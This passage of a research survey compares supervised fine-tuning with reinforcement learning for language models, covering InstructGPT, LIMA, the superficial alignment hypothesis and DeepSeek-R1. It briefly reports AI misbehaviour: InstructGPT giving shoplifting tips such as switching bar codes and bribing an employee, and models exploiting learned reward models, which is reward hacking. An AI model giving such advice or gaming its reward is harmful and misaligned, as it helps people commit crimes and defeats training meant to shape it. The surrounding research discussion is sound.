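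An inferred reward also doesn't always remove the need for SFT. GAIL worked on the T5 models only when they had been fine-tuned first, and PARED's best result with its full set of features came after SFT. Once developers have an SFT model, they can already follow the standard pipeline and train it with a reward from comparisons or from a program that checks answers. An inferred reward is worth using at that point only if it adds something to those rewards, but the studies here mostly compare it with SFT alone.

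The shift to model-written demonstrations has further weakened the case for inferring a reward. A classifier estimates how likely the demonstrator was to write each of the learner's responses. Developers who run the demonstrator model themselves can compute that probability directly, as DeepSeek does in on-policy distillation. Inferring a reward makes more sense when the demonstrator is a person, or a model whose company provides its text but not its token probabilities.

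## How much of an assistant's behavior comes from demonstrations

Most assistants learn first from demonstrations and then from preferences, so researchers can estimate what each step adds by comparing models from different points in that sequence. Qualities such as a helpful tone can't be checked against a correct answer, so researchers ask people or other models to judge the output. The estimate depends a good deal on what those judges reward.

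### Four versions of GPT-3

Ouyang and colleagues tested four versions of GPT-3 on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. Labelers liked plain GPT-3 least, followed by GPT-3 with a prefix that put it into an instruction-following mode, then the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model, and they liked the model trained with reinforcement learning most. To find the prefix, two of the researchers spent only an hour each writing candidates, and the team used the one that earned the highest reward-model score.

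In the best-known result, labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because InstructGPT, unlike plain GPT-3, had also learned from demonstrations. The comparison with the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model comes closer, and InstructGPT won it 73.4% of the time.

The Bradley-Terry formula converts these win rates into gaps in points, which makes the steps easier to compare. The last two rows show versions of GPT-3 that the team fine-tuned on about a million examples each, one on FLAN and the other on T0, which are both collections of academic language tasks.

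| Opponent of InstructGPT (all 175 billion parameters) | InstructGPT's win rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-3 | 85% | 1.7 |
| GPT-3 with the prefix | 71% | 0.9 |
| SFT model | 73.4% | 1.0 |
| FLAN model | 78% | 1.3 |
| T0 model | 79% | 1.3 |

Demonstrations may well have contributed as much as reinforcement learning to the total improvement over plain GPT-3. If gaps between models added up, the SFT model would be 0.7 points above plain GPT-3, and reinforcement learning would account for about 60% of the improvement. But adding gaps exaggerates the total. The SFT model beat the FLAN model about 70% of the time, from which the formula predicts that InstructGPT would beat the FLAN model 87% of the time, but it did so only 78% of the time. The prediction for T0 is too high by a similar amount. The SFT model's lead over plain GPT-3 was therefore probably more than 0.7 points.

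GPT-3 with the prefix did worse than the SFT model in direct comparisons. The table also shows it slightly ahead of the SFT model, but the margins of error, four and two percentage points, are wide enough to explain that difference.

Even the 73.4% figure measures the benefit of adding a stage, not whether comparisons improve a model more than demonstrations do for the same effort and computation. The demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts. The later stages used human rankings for 33,000 prompts and another 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, and training the final model took about 12 times as much computation as training the SFT model. As with the Reddit summaries, nobody tried spending the extra effort on more or better demonstrations.

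The labelers who preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 had also supplied its training data. Labelers who had produced no training data preferred it at about the same rate, so any learning of the first group's personal tastes had little effect on the result.

Long Ouyang took the results as a reason to focus mostly on reinforcement learning. In a 2022 talk, Ouyang said OpenAI still used supervised learning as a tool, but "it's just not the main one" (quoted in Andresen, 2022, *OpenAI's InstructGPT*). That describes the research better than the products, since text-davinci-002, which OpenAI was then selling as an InstructGPT model, had not itself been trained with reinforcement learning.

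The results for FLAN and T0 also show that what the demonstrations covered mattered far more than how many there were. Training on a million academic examples produced a worse assistant than training on 13,000 prompts with responses from contractors. Ouyang and colleagues point out that academic datasets favor tasks that a program can score easily, such as classification and question answering. Those two tasks made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

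### Tone and safety

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations accounts for about three quarters of InstructGPT's improvement in tone over GPT-3. In OpenAI's published figures, which average over model sizes, labelers rated 81.1% of GPT-3's responses as appropriate for a customer assistant, compared with 88.0% for the SFT models and 90.2% for InstructGPT.

Toxicity is more complicated because it depends on the instructions in the prompt. The team had models complete sentences, many from offensive contexts, and scored the completions with Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector. These are the average scores for the largest models (lower is less toxic).

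| Instruction before the sentence | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be polite and respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

SFT made the model slightly less toxic under all three conditions. Reinforcement learning kept that improvement when the prompt asked for respect, reversed it when the prompt gave no instruction, and made the model much more toxic when the prompt asked for offensive language. It seems to have made the model more obedient rather than more decent, as one would expect given that contractors had put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness in the training data. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 only listed more questions like it, such as how to get away with murder. InstructGPT suggested switching bar codes and bribing an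 employee.

The SFT model's low toxicity may be less impressive than it looks. Human raters also found it the least toxic model, but they liked its completions least and thought they followed least well from the preceding text. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it often wrote very short or broken completions, which are less likely to contain toxic content.

### Eighty examples, then a thousand

Demonstrations can also target safety directly. For OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021), published the year before InstructGPT, Irene Solaiman and Christy Dennison chose eight sensitive topics, including violence, health and political opinion, and wrote down how a model should behave on each. On health, for example, it should not diagnose conditions or prescribe treatment. They wrote 80 questions with answers that followed these rules, and used them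 to fine-tune versions of GPT-3 ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The dataset was about 120 kilobytes, roughly one five-millionth the size of GPT-3's training text.

As a control, the experiment included models fine-tuned on a similar amount of text in a similar style but without the targeted values. Three people rated each of 120 samples per model size, and the models trained on the 80 answers followed the intended behavior most closely. If those models had learned only to write calm, well-formed answers, they should have done no better than the controls, so the values in the examples must have had their own effect. The effect grew with model size, which suggests that larger models needed fewer examples. However, the samples came from only 40 prompts, and the researchers revised the dataset in response to their evaluations, so the result probably overstates how well the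 method works.

*LIMA* used 1,000 examples to train a general assistant. Its developers fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on them, without preference data or reinforcement learning. They took 750 examples from online communities, mostly highly rated answers from Stack Exchange and articles from wikiHow, and wrote 200 themselves in a consistent, helpful tone. The remaining 50 came from an academic collection.

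Crowd workers compared LIMA's responses with those of other assistants on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's response equal or better 65% of the time against text-davinci-003, 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. LIMA also tended to beat a LLaMA model of the same size that had been fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. The researchers examined 50 responses more closely, rated half of them excellent and found that 44 met the prompt's requirements.

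These win rates count ties in LIMA's favor, so people preferred GPT-4's response outright 57% of the time. A more serious problem is that the other models differed from LIMA in almost everything, including their pretraining. LIMA may have beaten text-davinci-003 because a thousand good demonstrations are worth more than RLHF, or because LLaMA was a better model to start from. The researchers didn't apply RLHF to LIMA and compare the two versions, which they would have needed to do to measure what RLHF adds. The test prompts may also have suited LIMA. Members of the team wrote most of them, and although separate groups wrote the training and test prompts, the groups talked to each other and ended up with some shared ideas.

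Describing LIMA's dataset as "only 1,000 examples" also understates its size. The responses averaged nearly 700 tokens, with those from wikiHow averaging 1,811. The full set came to about 685,000 response tokens, slightly more than all of InstructGPT's demonstrations. LIMA shows that long, careful answers to varied prompts can teach a model a lot, but it doesn't show that an assistant needs less text than OpenAI's contractors wrote.

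Only 13 of the demonstrations declined a harmful request in whole or in part. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it was more likely to fail when the intent was implicit. The few refusals apparently taught it to refuse obviously harmful requests like the ones it had seen, which is much less than a public product needs.

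### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* drew a general conclusion, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment training teaches it which of the many formats it already knows it should use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough. OpenAI had similarly suggested that InstructGPT's training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, on the grounds that this training used less than 2% of the computation and data used in pretraining.

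Under the hypothesis, neither demonstrations nor preferences add much, so it doesn't favor demonstrations over preferences. But if training only has to select a format, demonstrations are a simple way to do it, and an expensive reinforcement learning stage is harder to justify.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the claim on two tasks with definite answers, school mathematics and questions that require combining several facts. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and separately on 1,000 examples of each task. GPT-4o then compared the answers, using the same instructions as the LIMA study.

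| Task | Accuracy, LIMA examples | Accuracy, task examples | GPT-4o preferred LIMA model | GPT-4o preferred task model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-step questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

General examples were a poor substitute for task-specific ones. This alone doesn't refute the hypothesis, because 1,000 mathematics examples are also a small set and may have brought out ability the model already had. The stronger evidence against it is that accuracy kept rising with more data. Across several model families, accuracy followed a power law, proportional to D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted to each case. If b were 4, for example, ten times as many examples would raise accuracy by a factor of about 1.8.

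Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the models' wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the training sets grew to their full size of several thousand examples. They conclude that the hypothesis describes style well but capabilities poorly.

In the mathematics row, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that got about 85% of the problems wrong, apparently because it answered like a chatbot. People may share some of this weakness, since LIMA's human judges agreed with GPT-4 about as often as they agreed with one another. Preference-based evidence, including that for InstructGPT and LIMA, may therefore overstate how much of an assistant's quality can come from a change of style. The problem isn't universal, as the judge did prefer the more accurate model on the multi-step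 questions.

### Measuring adaptation in bits

Part of the disagreement is about words, since the original hypothesis doesn't define "knowledge", "capabilities" or a small number of examples. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a quantity that researchers can estimate. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, let

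C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T, given θ.

The program can use the pretrained model without counting it toward the program's length, but must contain everything else it needs. Without the model, a program that solves school mathematics problems would presumably be enormous, because it would have to interpret English. With the model, the program might be only a prompt. In these terms, the hypothesis is that a pretrained model makes a short program enough for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one.

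Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, but any program that works gives an upper limit. The team built programs in three ways:

- A prompt with instructions or worked examples, which the program places before each question.
- A set of training examples, on which the program fine-tunes the model before answering.
- A small set of additional weights, which the program attaches to the model.

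Researchers measured program length by using the model itself to compress the prompts and examples, then counting the bits. They didn't count ordinary software libraries. Prompts gave the best results for the shortest programs, training examples for medium-length ones, and additional weights for the longest.

Some of the programs were very short. The three pretrained models started with accuracies between 2.6% and 29.6% on school mathematics. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. On English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter version's BLEU score from 22.6 to 34.4. Following instructions took more information, and the models reached their best scores with programs of just over a megabyte.

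Under this framework, both sides can be partly right. A program of 151 kilobytes took the larger Olmo model to 78.4% on mathematics, but much longer programs barely improved on that. Vergara-Browne and colleagues infer that reaching the highest scores may require far more information, which is compatible with the steady gains Raghavendra and colleagues saw. How superficial adaptation looks therefore depends on the target score. But the hypothesis no longer has a definite answer, because the team declines to say how short a program must be, or how high a score, for adaptation to count as superficial.

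They also compared pretrained models with the finished versions their developers released. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed a program of about 600 kilobytes to reach its best score on mathematics and about three megabytes for instruction following. For the finished model, anything beyond about one kilobyte made little difference, because post-training had moved the necessary information into the weights. The developers had included training data for both benchmarks, which may explain part of the effect. The comparison also treats post-training as a single step, so it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from SFT and how much from later training.

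A small set of demonstrations can still be important. OpenAI's 80 answers took up 120 kilobytes before compression, and 80 answers teaching the opposite values would have taken up about the same. If so little information can steer a model either way, the pretrained model already contains both kinds of behavior, and the few kilobytes that determine which one it shows may matter most for safety.

### Unfamiliar prompts and varied answers

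Training one model both ways, with SFT and with RLHF, is a fairer test of RLHF than comparing finished products. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) examined how each stage of the pipeline affects how well a model handles inputs unlike its training data and how much its outputs vary. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) summarizes the result as a trade-off in which SFT gave more varied outputs but overfitted and handled unfamiliar inputs less well, while RLHF handled them better but could reduce variety.

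The difference on unfamiliar inputs makes sense because a reward model can score any response the policy writes, including ones no demonstrator would have thought of. The loss of variety is also expected with a weak KL penalty.

Still, models trained only on demonstrations can generalize a good deal. *LIMA*'s training set contained only single exchanges, yet the model could hold longer conversations, and adding 30 sample conversations greatly improved this ability. On 20 test prompts unlike anything in its training data, 45% of its responses were excellent, close to the 50% in the main sample, although 20 prompts are too few to detect a moderate drop. InstructGPT could follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, despite having seen very little of either in fine-tuning. Andresen reports that Ouyang, when interviewed, was unsure whether the training method was responsible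 and suspected that the variety of customers' requests explained it. If so, some of the generalization that people attribute to RLHF depends on the prompts and would also appear with good demonstrations for the same prompts.

A claim that one training stage "reduces diversity" is incomplete without the measure used. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured diversity after each training stage in a series of models trained under controlled conditions. It separated the spread of probability over the next token from the differences between complete outputs, and found that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

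### Checkpoints from open models

Some developers now publish a copy of their model after every training stage, so outsiders can see when a behavior appears. Becker and colleagues counted Olmo 3 Instruct's refusals to write biographies, and most of these first appeared with direct preference optimization (DPO). The demonstrations therefore did little to teach the model to admit ignorance, at least in this case.

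In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and compared their answers with what a simple classifier could detect from their internal states. Across six pretrained models and their post-trained versions, the classifier separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked human texts as more AI-like. Post-training made the answers worse on average. In the two models with checkpoints for each stage, the decline happened during SFT.

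Post-training changed the models' answers but preserved the internal information, which Laubrock considers largely consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis. However, when Laubrock combined the lower layers of one checkpoint with the upper layers of another, the decline depended on weights in the early layers, so the change was not limited to the last steps before the output. Post-training also corrected the answers of several pretrained models that had answered badly when asked whether negated statements were true, although their internal states distinguished true from false almost perfectly.

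Judging authorship is a narrow skill that few users ask for, so the timing of this decline is weak evidence of when a model becomes helpful or polite. Laubrock gives better evidence of what demonstrations can do in a further experiment, which fine-tuned models on two datasets that were identical except that one also contained 2,000 authorship judgments of news texts. The extra examples improved the models' answers about newspaper articles and textbook summaries. On chat messages, they made the models rank human and AI texts the wrong way round, even though every label in the training data was correct.

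## Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning compared on checkable tasks

Judges who reward style over accuracy matter less when a program can check the answer. In mathematics, programming and games, developers can use a verifiable reward, which a program computes by comparing an answer with a known solution or running code against tests. Nobody has to read the responses, so a model can train on millions of its own attempts, and researchers can measure success without relying on anyone's taste.

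With these rewards, researchers studying demonstrations shifted from asking which model people prefer to asking whether a model that learned by copying solutions handles changed problems as well as one that learned by trial and error. Later experiments have considerably weakened an influential claim from early 2025 that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) memorizes while reinforcement learning generalizes.

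### Reasoning without demonstrations

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero without an SFT stage. The company's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains that the team suspected human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. Training started from the pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base and used a short template with one pair of tags for the reasoning and another for the answer.

DeepSeek trained the model with GRPO, comparing 16 of its responses to each question. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for using the tags properly. It did not score the reasoning itself. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen models exploit them during large-scale training. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 responses each. The total of about 5.3 million responses was roughly 20 times as many as in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning.

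During reinforcement learning, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. As training went on, the responses grew longer, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. Its use of the word "wait" also rose suddenly. The model had not learned any of this from fine-tuning examples, but after pretraining it could already solve almost one problem in six, so there were correct answers to reward from the start.

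DeepSeek-R1-Zero also had faults that its reward didn't measure. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and it was weak at writing and at open-ended questions. DeepSeek therefore restored SFT for the model it called DeepSeek-R1, which went through four stages:

1. SFT on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style.
2. Reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, including one for the share of words in the intended language.
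3. SFT on the model's own best responses, mixed with examples of other tasks such as writing.
4. Reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards for reasoning and learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The third stage used about 800,000 examples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). Rewarding consistent language slightly lowered accuracy, but DeepSeek accepted the loss to make the reasoning readable. In the last stage, the team used preference-based rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

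Demonstrations were thus reintroduced mainly to improve qualities that a program can't check. The model had reached high accuracy on competition mathematics without them, though this may depend on starting with a pretrained model this strong. By the third stage, many of the demonstrations came from a model trained with reinforcement learning.

### A card game and a walk through the city

The slogan comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, a paper published in the same month. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts text and images, on two tasks and then tested it with the rules changed.

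In the card game, the model receives four cards and must combine their values into a formula that equals 24, using each card once. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. At test time they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through real streets. It trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and had to answer at test time with relative ones such as "slightly left". The team also tested changes in visual input. In the card game, the model trained on black suits and was tested on red ones. In the navigation task, it trained on routes in New York City and was tested on routes in other cities.

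The two models in each pair started from the same checkpoint, which had already had some SFT. One then received more SFT and the other reinforcement learning, with equal computation. The table shows their scores under the changed conditions. For the two rows about direction words, the score is the share of individual steps that were correct.

| Task and change | Shared start | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
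|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation from text, new direction words | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation from images, new direction words | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards as images, new suit color | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation from images, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

Reinforcement learning improved every score, while SFT lowered them all. Reinforcement learning also made the model better at recognizing the cards in images, and SFT made it worse. Ten further SFT runs with different settings did not fix this.

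The size of the effects varies widely, though. After reinforcement learning, the model still failed 85% of the text hands under the new values, so it was far from mastering arithmetic in general. The result for new cities beat the previous best of 44.0% by a wide margin, but all three scores in that row are multiples of one-eighteenth, so they may rest on very few routes. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is so complete that it suggests the model was still giving compass directions, which would score close to zero however well it understood the streets.

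Reinforcement learning also had the help of a program that checked each attempt and reported the result, so the model could try again. With one check, the score on the text card game under the new values rose by only 0.48 percentage points. With ten checks and the same total computation, it rose by 5.99 points. Practice at correcting mistakes therefore accounts for much of the improvement on that task.

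Reinforcement learning depended on SFT in these experiments, which the paper's title leaves out. When Chu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the original Llama model without SFT on the text card game, every run failed. The model wrote long, rambling responses from which the program could not extract an answer to reward. SFT fixed the format, and reinforcement learning could then improve the content. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had learned through reinforcement learning without SFT, and Chu and colleagues attribute the difference to the pretrained model. Too much SFT was also a problem, since a model that began reinforcement learning from an overtrained checkpoint kept applying the training rule and never recovered under the new one.

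### Better demonstrations for the same game

A model trained only on examples where a jack counts as 10 can fit them without using the sentence that gives the jack's value. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested whether this explained the failures. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

The Sokoban demonstrations always called the moves up, down, left and right. A Qwen model fine-tuned on them solved 98% of the ordinary puzzles but none when the prompt renamed the moves, for example as numbers. In another test, the prompt specified numbers but the game accepted only the original words, and the model solved 93% of the puzzles. It could still play, but it was ignoring the instruction to use the new names.

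The remedy was to change the names in the training data. When each demonstration used four random words for the moves and explained them in the prompt, success with unfamiliar names rose from zero to between 84% and 92%. This was not enough for the card game. The table shows success rates for the Qwen model, with face-card values varied during training in the second and fourth rows.

| Training | Training rule | All face cards worth 5 | Face cards worth 11, 12, 13 | Five cards instead of four |
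|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 61% | 23% | 6% | 0% |
| SFT, answers only, varied prompts | 78% | 71% | 7% | 1% |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 95% | 90% | 86% | 26% |
| SFT, worked reasoning, varied prompts | 96% | 93% | 89% | 29% |
| Reinforcement learning | 93% | 80% | 80% | 22% |

Lin and colleagues attribute much of SFT's poor reputation to unvarying prompts, but varied prompts raised success by only one point on the rule change that Chu and colleagues used. That rule introduces numbers above 10, which the model had never had to combine. Worked reasoning accounted for almost all of the improvement, because answers alone omit the procedure that would carry over to new numbers.

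The worked reasoning came from a newer model, Qwen3-8B, which the team had trained on the same games with reinforcement learning. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt and kept the correct ones. The SFT models therefore learned from the outputs of a stronger model trained with reinforcement learning, while the reinforcement learning baseline learned mostly from its own attempts, after ten steps of SFT on the same kind of reasoning. The experiment refutes the claim that training on demonstrations can't generalize to new rules. It doesn't show that developers could have skipped reinforcement learning, because without it they would have needed another source of demonstrations.

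### An early peak

Chu and colleagues compared the two methods at the end of training. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) tested the same kind of model at many checkpoints throughout training and started reinforcement learning from different checkpoints. "OOD" means out of distribution, or unlike the training data.

On the card game, the Llama model had learned the output format by checkpoint 50. Its accuracy under the unfamiliar rule kept rising until checkpoint 140, then fell until the run ended at checkpoint 1,100. Meanwhile, its accuracy under the training rule kept improving and its loss on new hands under that rule kept falling, so an ordinary check for overfitting would not have revealed the decline.

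Reinforcement learning recovered some of the lost accuracy, but only when it started from checkpoints between about 420 and 1,200, and it seldom beat the early peak. Jin and colleagues attribute this range to the model solving roughly 40% to 80% of hands under the training rule at those checkpoints, which gave the algorithm plenty of successes and failures to compare.

They also suggest that SFT does harm by making correct answers less likely when they differ from the demonstration. The cards 2, 3, 4 and 6 make 24 as 6 × 4 × (3 − 2) and as 2 × 6 + 3 × 4. If the demonstration contains the first formula, the SFT loss lowers the probability of the second, although both are correct. In reinforcement learning, a program that checks the result gives both the same reward.

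Jin and colleagues found the same pattern on a broader set of tests. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on public reasoning data and then trained it with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

| Test | SFT checkpoint with the best unfamiliar score | End of SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of six tests | 59.7 | 62.5 | 62.9 |
| Unfamiliar tasks, average of six tests | 55.3 | 51.1 | 54.6 |
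| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 61.4 | 52.1 | 52.3 |
| Difficult academic questions (MMLU-Pro) | 67.1 | 65.7 | 71.4 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 67.0 | 59.5 | 65.2 |

The last three rows show three of the six tests in the second average, and reinforcement learning affected them differently. It raised the academic score well above the early peak but restored little of the lost ability to follow precise instructions. The comparison also favors SFT, because the researchers used the unfamiliar tests to choose its best checkpoint, and a developer without such tests would not know when to stop training.

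Still, the experiment shows that much of the apparent difference between the two methods in the original result came from comparing a model that had trained too long on narrow data with one that had been partly repaired. The same paper tried to locate the damage in the model's weights. It split each weight matrix into a set of directions and a strength for each, and found that restoring the old strengths changed little while restoring the old directions changed a lot. But training had barely altered the strengths, so restoring all the directions comes close to undoing the training, which does little to explain why the model forgot.

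### Equal numbers of attempts

In these comparisons, reinforcement learning and SFT often learn from very different amounts of data. In a typical setup, reinforcement learning makes eight attempts at every problem, while SFT gets one correct solution. Hou, Zhang and colleagues varied both the number of solutions and their source in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (ICML, 2026).

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 17,391 mathematics problems and tested it on 12 sets of questions in other areas, including science, planning and flight bookings. Some of the SFT solutions came from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and others from the copy of Qwen2.5-7B they had already trained with reinforcement learning. In the matched condition, each problem appeared with as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had found for it. The data contained about 39,600 correct solutions in all and about 98,600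 incorrect ones. The table shows average scores on the 12 tests.

| Training | One correct solution per problem | Number of attempts matched |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| SFT on solutions from the stronger model | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| SFT on solutions from the reinforcement-trained copy | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| SFT on 90% from the copy, 10% from the stronger model | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 43.8 | 43.8 |

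With equal numbers of attempts, SFT did as well as reinforcement learning. The 90% mixture's lead of 0.6 points is too small to mean much, since the team trained each model only once and the margin of error from the test questions alone is about 0.4 points for each score. With a newer starting model, Qwen3-8B-Base, reinforcement learning scored 42.5, SFT on the copy's solutions scored 42.1, and SFT on the stronger model's solutions scored 39.7.

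Two of the 12 tests, MMLU-Pro and a variant of it, account for most of the original gap. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, the model fine-tuned on one solution per problem from the stronger model scored 1.1%, far below chance, apparently because it didn't give answers in the expected form. Without the two tests, the averages in the one-solution condition are 44.7 for reinforcement learning, 43.2 for SFT on the copy's solutions and 41.7 for SFT on the stronger model's. The order is the same, but the largest gap shrinks from 8.9 points to 3.0.

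Even with the same total computation, training once on every solution gave higher scores on the unfamiliar tests than repeating a smaller set over several epochs. In earlier work on long chains of reasoning, repetition had beaten fresh data, so that advantage may not extend to subjects far from the training problems.

Hou and colleagues think additional solutions help because they include rarer methods. They used a model to label the solutions and found 138 methods, such as factoring and proof by contradiction. One solution per problem covered 101 of these, eight covered 132, and the attempts made during reinforcement learning covered 137. When the team removed solutions with rare methods from the SFT data, the trained model used those methods correctly 40 times on MMLU-Pro instead of 108. This shows that the model learned the methods from the data, but the counts don't measure how much the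 methods raised its overall score.

As in the card game experiment, the best demonstrations came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on these demonstrations transfers what that model learned, so developers must run reinforcement learning first.

### Four differences in one comparison

SFT and reinforcement learning usually differ in at least four ways: who wrote the responses, whether the model learns from wrong answers, how much data and computation are used, and how far the model moves from its starting point. Some methods share one of these features with SFT and another with reinforcement learning, which helps to separate their effects.

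| Method | Who writes the responses | Effect of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on another model's solutions | Another model | None, if filtered out |
| SFT on the learner's own correct answers | The learner | None |
| On-policy distillation | The learner | A teacher corrects it token by token |
| Reinforcement learning with a checker | The learner | The whole response becomes less likely |

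On-policy distillation, which DeepSeek used to combine its expert models, is the most informative case. With π_T for the teacher's probabilities, training tries to minimize

average of Σ [log π(y_t | s_t) − log π_T(y_t | s_t)],

where the average is over the learner's own responses and s_t is the text before token t. This is the reverse divergence, from the learner to the teacher. Suppose a learner asked for the capital of Australia writes "It's Sydney", having given "Sydney" a probability of 80%, and the teacher gives it 1%. The term for that token is ln 80, or about 4.4 nats, while the term for "It's" is close to zero if the two models agree on it. A checker would mark the whole response wrong without indicating which word was at fault.

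Like SFT, on-policy distillation imitates a teacher and needs no reward. If it still preserves old skills as reinforcement learning does, the reward is not what preserves them. According to a literature review by Hou and colleagues, on-policy distillation reduces the forgetting seen with ordinary SFT and needs less data and computation than reinforcement learning. Its main drawback is that it requires a teacher that already has the skill and whose token probabilities are available.

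A worked example suggests why forgetting should depend on whether the model or a demonstrator writes the training responses. Suppose a model solves a problem with method A in 15% of attempts and method B in 5%, and fails in nearly all the rest. It can become perfect by dropping its failures and keeping A and B in the same proportion. The divergence from the new model to the old one is then ln(1/0.2), or 1.6 nats. If a demonstrator always uses method C, which the old model would have used once in 1,000 attempts, the divergence from a perfect copy of the demonstrator to the old model is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Both new models solve the problem every time, but the copy's divergence is over four times as large, and it is more likely to have forgotten something.

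In practice, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that SFT caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning when models learned new tasks, and shifted their output probabilities further. Lin and colleagues describe similar results from a team that trained models on mathematics. After reinforcement learning, the models stayed closer to the original and improved on other subjects, while after SFT they often got worse on tasks that need no reasoning. A KL penalty is not necessary for models to stay close to the original. Hou and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both ran reinforcement learning without one, so any closeness came from training on the model's own responses.

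How far training moves a model from its starting point explains forgetting better than it explains success under new rules. Lin and colleagues added penalties to SFT that kept the model near its starting weights or token probabilities. The penalties helped with renamed instructions, but less than varied prompts did, and they could slightly lower performance on ordinary and harder problems. Such penalties can't teach a procedure that the demonstrations left out, but they can protect what the model already knows. In the experiments on new facts and hallucination, a similar penalty prevented most of the loss of old knowledge.

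Learning from wrong answers is useful but not essential, and either right or wrong answers alone can apparently provide most of the benefit of training. In Hou and colleagues' matched condition, SFT copied the incorrect solutions in full, including their wrong final answers, so training made them more likely. Reinforcement learning would make them less likely, yet scores on unfamiliar tests still rose. A model that graded a sample of these solutions rated the reasoning correct or mostly correct in 91% of cases, and a second model put the figure at 82%. Replacing about 10,000 of the incorrect solutions with correct ones made little difference to the score (43.4 instead of 43.7). *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* describes an experiment in which penalizing wrong answers, without rewarding right ones, often matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning.

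GRPO learns nothing from problems that the model always or never solves, so reinforcement learning also concentrates, in effect, on problems of medium difficulty. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes part of reinforcement learning's advantage over SFT to this selection and proposes filtering SFT data to close the gap in models that handle images. Hou and colleagues similarly found that dropping the problems that reinforcement learning had never solved improved SFT's scores on unfamiliar tests, even though it left about a third fewer examples.

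No experiment has varied all four differences at once, but present evidence suggests that the source and content of the data matter most. In Hou and colleagues' main experiment, changing the author of the solutions made a seven-point difference when the number of attempts was held equal. Increasing the number of solutions per problem from one to a matched number added five points when the solutions came from the reinforcement-trained copy, and under two when they came from the stronger model. Once reinforcement learning has produced good solutions to copy, the choice between the two loss functions seems to matter less than either of these changes.

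### Selecting strategies and adding new ones

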